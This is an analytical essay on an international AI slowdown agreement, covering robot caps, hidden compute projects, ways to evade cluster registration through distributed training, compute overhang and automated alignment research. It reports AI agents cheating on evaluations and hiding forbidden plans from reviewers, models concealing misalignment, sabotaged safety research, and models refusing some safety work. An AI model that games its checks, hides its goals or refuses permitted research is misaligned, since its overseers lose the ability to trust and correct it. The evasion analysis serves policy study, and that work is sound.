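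Robot sales show little sign yet of explosive growth. Deloitte reports that annual sales of industrial robots have stayed at roughly 500,000 since 2021, and thinks they could reach 1 million by 2030. At the current rate, selling 80 million robots would take 160 years. If the forecasts of explosive growth proved wrong, a cap this high would cost the economy little beyond the expense of monitoring. If they proved right, the cap would still allow the economy to change enormously. In the scenario, Kokotajlo expects only 8% of Americans to have jobs by 2036–37.

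### Automated laboratories

In an automated laboratory, an AI chooses an experiment, robots mix the materials and measure the result, and the AI uses the result to choose the next experiment. Such laboratories may become common soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 47% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely resemble a scenario in which AI can run semi-autonomous research laboratories, among other advances.

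A robot limit would barely affect most alignment research, such as the lie detector tests in the earlier example, because that work needs chips rather than robots. Medicine, materials science and the development of new chips would suffer more. A cancer laboratory with 200 robots would need $40 million for permits at the scenario's price, and it would have to bid against manufacturers that could profit from them immediately. It might use human technicians instead, but its experiments would then have to wait for them. Forethought expects some technologies to advance slowly until there is much more equipment for physical experiments, so the limit could delay useful discoveries along with dangerous ones.

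The number of robots is also a poor guide to the danger. Ten robots that assemble viruses deserve more attention than 10,000 that move boxes. The Canadian team made horsepox from mail-order DNA, which shows that worrying biology doesn't require an industrial workforce. Inspectors in the special economic zones would have to examine the experiments themselves, and telling permitted work from forbidden work would be as hard for them as for inspectors at a research cluster.

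Governments could reserve cheap permits for medical research or exempt small laboratories from the cap. Inspectors would still need to see what the laboratories did, because an exemption without inspection would remove the protection where it matters most.

### Deciding what counts as a robot

Regulators can measure different AI chips in a common unit, H100-equivalents, but they have no similar unit for a robot arm, a self-driving excavator and a machine that fills test tubes. If each machine needed one permit regardless of size, companies would have a reason to build larger machines with more arms.

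The robotics industry's definition of a robot requires some autonomy and movement along at least two programmable axes. *Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics and Industrial Machinery*, a submission to the US government by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, acknowledges that people can disagree about what this definition covers. It also notes that the definition leaves out drones and autonomous cars. An agreement meant to prevent a military imbalance would need to cover drones, however. The choice of definition can greatly change the number of robots counted. Citigroup's *The Rise of AI Robots* forecasts 1.3 billion AI robots by 2035, but that figure includes machines that clean, drive and make deliveries.

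Robots would also be harder than chips to control at the factory. Making advanced chips requires rare machines from a few suppliers, whereas a humanoid robot mostly uses the same kinds of parts as a car. Inspectors could track precision reducers, but companies might build more reducer factories or design robots that don't need them. Robots can also move around once they are built. In Plan A's story, some of them build apartments, and they would presumably have to leave the special economic zones to do it. RAND finds no straightforward way to restrict dangerous combinations of advanced AI and agile robots without also holding back useful ones.

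Controlling computing would help, since robots are far less useful without capable AI to direct them. If that AI ran only in monitored data centres, governments could cut off a robot factory that broke the rules. They would have less power over robots that carried their own chips.

### Dividing the permits

No obvious rule exists for dividing the permits between countries. Equal shares would give the average American about four times as many robots as the average Chinese person. Shares based on population would give China about four times as many robots as the United States. The reviewer who doubts the permit price says that shares based on existing robots would favour China even more, and that the United States would object. He expects dividing the permits to be the hardest part of Plan A to negotiate.

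China may be especially reluctant to accept a low limit on robots. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025), in *Embodied AI*, report that Beijing expects AI-powered robots to bring true dominance in AI. The United States has a large lead in computing power, so China could agree to fewer robots than it could build in return for more chips. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* notes that the scenario rebalances the countries' shares of robots. But the post quotes critics who think China won't accept a permanent American lead and the United States won't give one up. To agree to a trade, both governments would have to believe that neither was giving away the more important technology.

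Other countries would also have to join. Binder thinks stopping automation entirely would be very hard, because any country that allowed it could become much richer within a few years. A cap is easier to accept than a ban, but a country outside the agreement could still attract factories that couldn't get permits elsewhere.

American politics could make negotiations even harder. The reviewer sees some risk that the cap would divide the parties, with Democrats wanting a low cap to protect jobs and Republicans wanting a high one to create wealth. Much of the policy advice in Washington now favours more robots. SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on a National Robotics Strategy* calls for faster adoption, partly to relieve labour shortages, and lists automated laboratories among the benefits.

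The permits could also raise a great deal of money, which the government would share among citizens under Plan A. If it sold 80 million permits at $200,000 each, it would collect $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for every American. This would make a robot economy much more popular with people who had lost their jobs. But Binder warns that governments may neglect citizens they no longer need as taxpayers or soldiers, as some rulers with oil wealth do today. A government that relied on permit sales would be in a similar position, and citizens would depend on it for their income.

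### Leaving robots for a later agreement

The reviewer would leave the robot cap out of the main deal and negotiate it a year or two later. Robots pose little threat to an agreement at first, and a dispute over permits could delay the more urgent controls on chips. This seems sensible while the world makes only about half a million industrial robots a year. It also fits Kokotajlo's view that the cap isn't a core principle.

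If robot production grew fourfold a year, a two-year delay would mean negotiating with an industry 16 times as large, with more owners and workers opposed to a limit. The reviewer also expects a large shock to employment around 2031, so the scenario's 2032 cap might come too late to soften it.

Governments could agree in advance on an event that would start negotiations, such as robot production reaching a certain level. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests triggers of this kind for an AI slowdown as a whole. People who doubt the danger could accept the triggers because they don't expect them to occur. The post favours the idea but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, since developers have already passed several supposed red lines with little hesitation.

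## What if someone cheats or the agreement ends?

A government that wanted to escape the limits could stay in the agreement and run a secret project, or leave and race openly. The AI Futures Project thinks the agreement is much more likely to fail in the second way. In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a team member estimates about a 10% chance that a secret project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the agreement dissolves or becomes much weaker by then. Another Plan A author estimates about a 20% chance that a secret project overtakes the legal ones or is on course to do so.

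### A hidden project

AI research uses a lot of compute, for experiments as well as final training runs, and a hidden project would have very little. This is the starting point for the project's claim that a cheating state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The share of existing chips that would be hidden is small, but its exact size is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten puts it at 1.5%, just above the project's 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4%. One of the plan's authors gives a median estimate of about 0.5%. In the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of 200 million, or 0.25%. That is about a thirtieth of what the leading companies had before the deal.

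The decade follows roughly from two of the project's figures. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson reports the project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes AI progress about five times as fast once AI does most of the research. By that rule, progress with a thirtieth of the compute would be about 11 times slower. If AI would take a year and a half at full speed to go from automating all coding to beating top experts, the hidden project would take about 16 years. The project's full model is more detailed, but this version makes it easy to see which assumptions matter.

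The estimate depends on the assumed rule for how compute affects the speed of progress. If ten times the compute made progress only three times as fast, a lack of compute would slow the hidden project less, and it would need under eight years. The size of the project also matters. With 1.5% of the chips instead of 0.25%, it would have six times the compute and would move about 3.5 times as fast.

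Leaked methods could change the answer even more. If the hidden project copied methods that were ten times as efficient, and this helped as much as ten times the compute, 16 years would shrink to about three. One of the plan's authors estimates that under total research transparency, about 38% of all progress in capabilities would reach a secret project. The estimate assumes that half of progress comes from methods and data, 67% of which leaks, and half from training compute, 10% of which leaks through stolen weights. If researchers worked at sites they couldn't leave, the total would be about 7%. Plan A accepts the larger leak to keep research open, so its safety against hidden projects depends on regulators holding methods back.

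The scenario's agreement begins about a year before AI can automate coding. The same hidden chips would be far more dangerous under a later agreement, if their owner already had AI that could do most of the research. The project also assumes that monitors would notice if a cheater used the permitted expert-level AIs for its own research.

The last condition is that nobody in the hidden project finds a radically better approach. One commenter points out that a human brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations per second, about as many as a single H100. If researchers learned to build AI that efficient, 500,000 chips would be plenty. A member of the team replied that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and that such jumps have been rare at small scale. This record makes a breakthrough seem unlikely in any one year, but it is weaker evidence that none will happen in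 14 years.

A government could plausibly hide 500,000 H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is larger than that. But the smuggled chips have many owners, and a government would have to collect and power them without any seller, owner or technician revealing it. It would then have to keep the secret for years while detection improved. In the scenario, reliable lie detectors for people arrive in the late 2030s, and by 2040 governments are very confident that no secret project exists. One reviewer of the plan gives about a 70% chance that lie detection works in time.

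The danger from a given number of hidden chips also depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. At the speeds assumed earlier, 500,000 chips could perform about 8 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. Many legal developers would have far more compute than this under Plan A, but under the MIRI agreement, that amount would be about 8,000 times the largest legal training run.

### Training spread over many small sites

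A cheat could also spread training across small clusters in different places, rather than hide one large cluster. The MIRI agreement requires owners to register clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, and it counts machines in different places as one cluster if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that almost no home or office has a connection that fast, so ordinary people wouldn't break the rule by accident. The threshold is still much slower than the links inside an AI data centre, and the drafters expected that connections below it would make training a dangerous model impractical.

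A state could cheat by placing thousands of small clusters in separate buildings and linking them over the ordinary internet. Each site would train on its own share of the examples and exchange proposed changes to the weights with the others. The draft forbids this, because it covers any chips that are networked to work together. But inspectors who found one site would see what looked like a small, legal cluster, and its owner could deny any connection to the rest.

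A site could send a trillion weights, at one byte each, in about five minutes at 25 gigabits per second, but would need more than two hours on a one-gigabit office line. However, by early 2025 DeepMind had found a way to train across separate data centres with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, as Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 398*. With a saving that large, the office line could support training that would otherwise need a 100-gigabit link.

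MIRI's researcher reviewed the published experiments and built a simulator to predict how well such training would work at sizes nobody has tried. This work led to a new rule that a site must also register if its AI chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Under the old definition, an unregistered site could hold 48 chips with a third of an H100's speed and the same memory, but under the new one it can hold only 16. MIRI calculates that with this change, a secret frontier-scale run would cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites.

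The operation would then need tens of thousands of sites. Ten thousand sites with the equivalent of 16 H100s each would cost about $5 billion at the chip price given earlier. Each would draw only about 20 kilowatts, so electricity use wouldn't give the sites away, but the people working on them might. If 1,000 technicians looked after the sites, and each had a 0.5% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that none of them reported it that year would be under 1%. A government could use soldiers instead, who might be more reliable, but they would still have to visit tens of thousands of buildings to install and repair the equipment.

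Inspectors could also examine sites at short notice and look for traffic between them, but the operator could disguise the traffic or add misleading connections. The most useful safeguard is probably the census at the start of the agreement, which would leave few chips to spread around. MIRI concludes that a secret operation of this size is highly unlikely to evade all these checks. This seems reasonable, though the conclusion relies partly on a simulator that extrapolates far beyond existing experiments. Consumer devices are a much smaller worry, because training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, according to an AI Futures Project estimate reported by Astral Codex Ten.

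A cheat would need far less computing power to exceed the agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP than to train a frontier model. One unregistered site with 16 H100s would take about four years to reach the limit. Four perfectly linked sites would take about one year, as would eight sites at half the efficiency. A handful of technicians could run eight sites. MIRI's argument about tens of thousands of sites doesn't apply here, and the agreement would have to rely on 10^24 FLOP not being enough to train anything very dangerous.

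### How better methods weaken a fixed limit

That gets less true as methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of many tests into one scale of capability and used it to estimate that the compute needed for the same result falls about sixfold a year. After two years at that rate, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP today.

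Other estimates are mostly lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several, including one based on 231 language models, in which the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months. That is 2.7-fold a year, with an uncertainty range of about 1.8-fold to more than sixfold.

The table shows how much compute a training run would need today to match a run of 10^24 FLOP in later years. The last column assumes progress is ten times slower than the sixfold estimate, so one year's improvement takes ten years.

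| Years from now | Sixfold a year | Threefold a year | Ten times slower than sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 7.8 × 10^27 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^24 |

To keep pace with sixfold annual progress, members of the MIRI agreement would have to cut the limit from 10^24 FLOP to 2.8 × 10^22 after two years, and the registration threshold from 16 H100s to less than half of one. Otherwise, in about two and a half years, a run of 10^22 FLOP, which anyone may do without monitoring, would match a run of 10^24 FLOP today, which is forbidden. This would take a little over four years if progress were threefold a year, and 26 years if it were ten times slower than the sixfold rate. An agreement that might last decades therefore depends far more on slowing research than on choosing the right threshold at the start.

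According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions. If so, a compute limit set just low enough to rule out GPT-4.5 would have allowed GPT-5, the stronger model.

But researchers also need compute to develop better methods, so limiting chips might slow this kind of progress as well. Companies with little compute can copy other people's discoveries, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Evidently, they still have to work out how to use a method after reading about it.

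Some methods also help much more at large scale. In experiments by the research group MIT FutureTech, switching from an older network design to a modern transformer cut the compute needed 6-fold in runs of 10^15 FLOP, but 26-fold in runs 30 times larger. If the trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, the reduction would be about 20,000-fold. That is a huge extrapolation, but it shows why someone with a small cluster might overlook an important method, or find that it did little for them.

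One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion thinks about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large compute. If so, a halt that removed that 90% would make progress ten times slower, which is close to the last column of the table. The critic who wants to restrict publication expects researchers to find an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, in which case none of the columns would be much use. Past progress fits the first view better, but it is weak evidence of what determined researchers would find without large compute.

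### Compute overhang

If Plan A ended, all the chips built under it would be available for a race. This accumulated compute is the overhang, and Davidson compares it to dry tinder piled beside a fire.

In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes progress five times as fast, a race that broke out in 2033 would go 25 times as fast as one in 2030, and a race in 2040 about 600 times as fast. A transition that would take a year at the 2030 pace would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The 2040 speed-up is especially uncertain because the project gives a range for compute growth after 2033, which implies a speed-up of between about 240 and 1,600 times.

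Methods would accumulate as well. Companies under Plan A publish their algorithms, including any that the governments decide are too dangerous to use. A government that left the agreement could adopt all the forbidden ones at once. And with chips and published methods spread across many countries, more projects could start a race than can today.

How much harm a faster race would add depends on what would have happened without a deal. Davidson says that if a race today would almost certainly end in extinction, a faster one can't be much worse. But if today's limited compute would keep progress gradual, and the risk of extinction is only 10%, Plan A could create a very fast race that would otherwise never have happened.

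A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that the speed-ups are too high, because some steps in research take a fixed time. If an experiment takes a week to show a result, more chips won't shorten the week. If such waiting accounts for 5% of the original year, the transition could never take less than 18 days. A transition in 2033 would take about a month, and one in 2040 would take about 19 days instead of 14 hours. This is a strong objection to the most extreme figures, but a month is still very little time for governments to react.

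The reviewer who doubts the price of robot permits instead expects the risk to depend mainly on how much people know about aligning AI when the race begins, and a decade of research should have taught them a lot. He adds that a race wouldn't automatically go as fast as the chips allowed, since the people and AI systems in charge could choose to go slower. How much this knowledge would offset the danger depends on what kind it is. A training method that reliably produces honest models would still work in a two-week race, but there would be no time for a safety case that takes two months to prepare. Most of Plan A's safety in its early years comes from testing, monitoring and containment, which also take time. The reviewer's argument is therefore much stronger for a breakdown in the late 2030s, if alignment research has gone well, than for one in 2033.

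Davidson would instead begin by stopping the growth of compute and letting methods improve slowly. This would sacrifice some safety, because a large model that reasons in readable text is easier to supervise than a small, efficient one that doesn't. Improved methods would also leak to hidden projects, although developers could favour methods that only work at large scale or on special hardware. His main argument is that governments that start with few chips can build more if they later find that this is safer, but if they build the chips first, they would have to destroy extremely valuable data centres to change course. He isn't sure which approach is safer, and he supports Plan A's basic logic.

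### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A addresses the overhang by making the new chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep working. If either country broke the deal, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centres. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

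The sites' distance from the rival matters because neither country could easily defend buildings next to the other. One of the plan's authors hopes that no one would have to bomb the sites, since an owner about to lose one would destroy it rather than let the rival capture the chips. He thinks sites further away would be more likely to cause a war over who kept them, or to survive because destroying them was too much trouble.

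The United States and China would each keep a reserve of chips, called cold storage, that the other has agreed not to threaten. The reserves would match the balance before the deal, with 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. If the deal broke down, the world would in theory return to roughly where it started, but with far fewer chips and more knowledge about safety.

For this to work, a government has to notice the violation, decide to act and destroy the chips before the race is over. If the race takes two weeks, sampling that needs ten days to find a small number of false records is much too slow. But a country that turned all its data centres to forbidden research would leave far more evidence, and meters might show it within hours. Cheating would be harder to detect if the government tampered with the monitoring first, perhaps using millions of expert-level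 AIs to look for weaknesses. Davidson suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse such work. The cheating government could also disable the chips' shutdown mechanism, fly in troops to defend the data centres, and copy its model weights and methods elsewhere before the attack.

More countries would complicate matters. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. Neither country could then stop Europe on its own, and China and Europe together could start a race that the United States could not stop.

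Davidson's greatest doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence uses the prospect of retaliation to discourage a country from attacking, but this agreement needs a country to attack despite that prospect. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own in return. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%, a ratio of less than two to one. After the attacks, only the reserves would be left, and the ratio would be ten to one. China would have wrecked much of its economy and ended up further behind, so it might prefer to join the race.

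Each country would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well as data centres, because the cheat could soon rebuild if the factories and robots survived. By the late 2030s they would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying that much of the economy would be far greater.

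A threat can deter even if it might not be carried out. A leader might hesitate to risk most of the economy even if the chance of retaliation were only one in three. And a government that believed a rushed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would have good reason to strike, regardless of who would have more chips afterwards. But that belief would have to last through several changes of leadership. The threat would be most credible in the first years, when carrying it out would sacrifice little, and least credible around 2040, when a race would be fastest.

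Davidson's possible remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. This would remove the hesitation but make false alarms much more dangerous. If each of 200 data centres had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of triggering an attack by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in ten years would be about 18%. The other side might then retaliate.

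Friedman thinks vulnerable data centres could make the agreement less stable. Nuclear powers can wait during a crisis because some of their weapons would survive a first strike. But a government that expected to lose its data centres soon would have a reason to start racing immediately, or to seize or sabotage the other side's sites first. Friedman also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia merely as convenient locations. Both governments would have to agree to host buildings that a neighbour planned to destroy in a crisis.

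### Leaving the agreement

A country thinking of leaving the agreement will consider how well it would do in the race that follows. For China, much depends on how much its progress relies on American models. Drawing on work by IFP, ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones, instead of six to seven, if they couldn't follow them. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which, judging by past experience, should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that China makes up about half of this lead through distillation, which means training on the answers of a rival's model.

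According to ChinaTalk, followers also have other advantages, such as being able to buy training data for a tenth of its original price a few months after American companies have paid in full. American companies are now making distillation harder. Anthropic reports early signs that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them.

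However, in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released a version of its Kimi model that nearly closed the gap with American models, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded that China can catch up quickly. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling its models on an industrial scale, so Kimi may show how well China can follow American models rather than what it could do alone. If so, China would gain little by leaving an agreement while the United States stayed in and kept its models at the same level.

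Plan A would gradually remove this obstacle by giving China a larger share of the world's chips and making American methods public. If a 16-fold compute advantage is worth a 13-month lead, and the lead scales with the logarithm of the ratio, the scenario's advantage of 35 to 20 is worth less than three months. Davidson worries that China's stronger manufacturing could let it win a race that began from there, and that this could end in a global dictatorship. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship. But a future American president who worried more about China than about misaligned AI might want to leave the agreement before the American lead was gone.

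Friedman regards this as the central flaw. The agreement's attraction for Beijing would be better access to chips and methods, which is what Washington would be least willing to give. China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Inspectors can establish whether a country has broken a rule, but they can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rule once technology, leaders and the balance of power have changed.

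According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project's own analysis gives about a 48% chance that the Plan A agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, or 28% over the first five. One of the project's authors puts the five-year risk somewhat higher, at 35–40%, for Plan S, the near-total halt. The project thinks a growing economy would give people a reason to keep Plan A, whereas a halt would offer them much less in the meantime.

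Countries outside the agreement also strain it. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control parts of the chip supply, and Friedman expects each to bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and a share of the profits. The project describes worldwide participation as surprisingly easy, which is hard to reconcile with these countries' leverage.

Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse, backed by domestic laws that survive a change of government. He also wants outside arbitration and a waiting period before a country may withdraw. Such an agreement would be easier to sign and less disastrous if it collapsed, because fewer chips would have accumulated while it was in force. But the waiting period would need physical limits to support it, because six months' notice offers little protection if a government can start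 a two-week race on the day it gives notice.

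## How much safety could research under these limits produce?

Even a ten-year agreement would leave the world little safer if alignment researchers couldn't use the time well. They might lack time, people, compute, access to capable models or good ideas, and a secure research cluster supplies only some of these. One of Plan A's authors thinks solving alignment well enough to avoid the worst outcomes might take hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed. No proposed slowdown lasts that long, so the plan depends on AI systems doing most of the research.

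### Agents that reduce measurable failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known failures to reduce, one at a time. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. The agents worked on small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights.

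For each failure, four agents first surveyed existing research. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The agents could read one another's results and build on them. A monitor rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

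Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect one each method closed on three to five benchmarks. They combined the results using the geometric mean, which penalises a method that does badly on one benchmark. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and 2% on a third, the ordinary average is 34%, but the geometric mean is 17%. They also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

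For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and on almost every failure the trained models did better in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But the fixes were far from complete. In the runs that tested which parts of the system mattered, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap on sycophancy.

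Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

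The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. No cheating attempt became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

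### What a secure cluster would relieve

A shortage of people has limited this kind of work, because someone has to propose a method, run it and check that the fix holds elsewhere. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour. The shortage is already easing for problems where a benchmark can score the results, with or without a secure cluster.

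Compute wasn't scarce either. At half an hour each, 1,601 training runs would take about 800 chip-hours, which 1,000 chips could supply in an hour. This leaves out the compute for running the agents and evaluating the results. Harder problems would need much more compute. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably.

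If each trial took three days instead of 30 minutes, five agents sharing 150 trials would need 90 days of training time instead of 15 hours. Security checks on new code would add to the delay. A large cluster could run all 150 at once, but then no trial could build on an earlier result. For problems like these, a slowdown would provide the time to build on earlier results, which extra chips can't.

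A cluster would most clearly improve access to capable models. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 reduce all ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. Still, a weaker model did much of the alignment of a stronger one, and Plan A would need this to happen repeatedly. Outside researchers couldn't have tried this because they had no access to an unfinished frontier model, but they could buy that access at a Plan A site.

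### Deciding which research is worth doing

Good ideas are harder to supply. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the literature of a research area up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what human researchers published in 2026. The agents were better at finding the directions people were working on than at turning them into concrete approaches. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from AI, rated the AI proposals furthest below the human ones on chance of success. The AI proposals that matched no human paper did worst, so the agents apparently hadn't found good opportunities that people had overlooked.

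The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment also stayed mostly close to known methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their attempts used the same approach, which built on earlier published work. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a judge model rated as novel, benchmark scores were as good or better, but results on the behavioural audit improved for one failure and got worse for another.

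*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good safety research proposals from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Another researcher would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

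Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. The results do suggest that a model can be very capable in general but poor at this kind of judgement.

The human judgments used as the standard are also not very reliable. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that about ten minutes per proposal is too little time to form a considered opinion, and that the models couldn't search the web. The test measures agreement with researchers, who may all be wrong about which projects would succeed.

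A cluster can't supply this judgement directly, though it might attract more people who have it. One of Plan A's authors, replying to a reader on the AI Futures Project's scenario, agreed that making AI systems philosophically competent enough to take over the research may be very difficult. The author hopes that many people will have access to roughly human-level systems for many years and will make progress on the problem. That is a reason to open the clusters to outsiders, though the progress may not happen.

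### Why success on measurable failures may not carry over

A benchmark for sycophancy works because the tester knows the right answer and can see whether the model abandons it. Nobody has a similar test for whether a model that behaves well today would turn on people once it could succeed, because researchers can't safely give it the opportunity and watch. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, studies of deliberately misaligned models or measurements of internal activity, and then judge how well the results predict what the model would do with a real opportunity.

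Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this judgement could go badly wrong even if the AI researchers are honest. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI helps to show that the next one isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden goal. People approve the next generation if the overall assessment is reassuring. An error in that assessment could lead them to approve a misaligned system, which would then help assess its successor.

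Many papers may provide little more evidence than one if they share the same mistake. Suppose researchers begin with a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they reduce the odds of scheming by a factor of 1,024, leaving a chance of about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same mistaken view of how models behave, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, and the chance is still 33%. Using AIs as researchers could make this problem worse, because thousands of copies of one model would share the same blind spots and produce more papers than people can read closely.

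If AI systems are trained by rewarding research that looks correct to people, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would, and reviewers may not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model taking it.

Scientists in other fields make mistakes like these and eventually correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Being wrong about the aether for decades did little harm, but an alignment researcher who wrongly concludes that a superintelligence is safe may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

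There is some direct evidence that flawed safety research is hard to spot. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes a test with 11 sabotaged safety research projects. Given one sabotaged and one honest project, the best AI auditor would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People assisted by AI did slightly worse. More encouragingly, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports no confirmed sabotage when four frontier models worked as coding assistants on safety research, though two Claude models often refused some of the work. If current systems rarely sabotage research, honest mistakes are the more immediate problem.

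Bowkis and colleagues don't conclude that automated alignment research is hopeless. They suggest testing agents on finished research projects whose answers people know but the agents haven't seen, and developing ways to break difficult judgements into parts that people can check. A secure cluster would be a good place for this work. But the tests would use models that people can contain, and the results might not hold for a model that they can't.

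### How hard alignment might be

Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time and expert-level AI. In the approach he outlines in his interview with 80,000 Hours, researchers first contain AI systems and have independently trained systems monitor one another. They then use interpretability, better data and redesigned training to make systems that are as capable as top human experts and honest in practice, even if nobody can guarantee their honesty in every situation. Vast numbers of these systems then look for designs that people can understand or even prove safe. He doubts that human researchers could finish the work in a decade by themselves, but finds it plausible that they could do it in a few years with a billion honest AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed.

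At that speed, each AI researcher would do 100 years of thinking every year, or about 500 years during Plan A's roughly five-year pause at expert level. That is consistent with his co-author's range of hundreds to thousands of years, though it doesn't count the benefit of having a billion researchers or the delay while experiments run. These figures assume that the AI researchers are honest before the main alignment problem has been solved.

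Kokotajlo gives several reasons why a few months wouldn't be enough. Developers may have to stop and restart training with a different design more than once on the way to superintelligence. A safe system may also need more compute than an unsafe one. Above all, a capable system that knew it was misaligned might hide this until it no longer had to, so developers who quickly found and fixed faults could still miss the most dangerous one.

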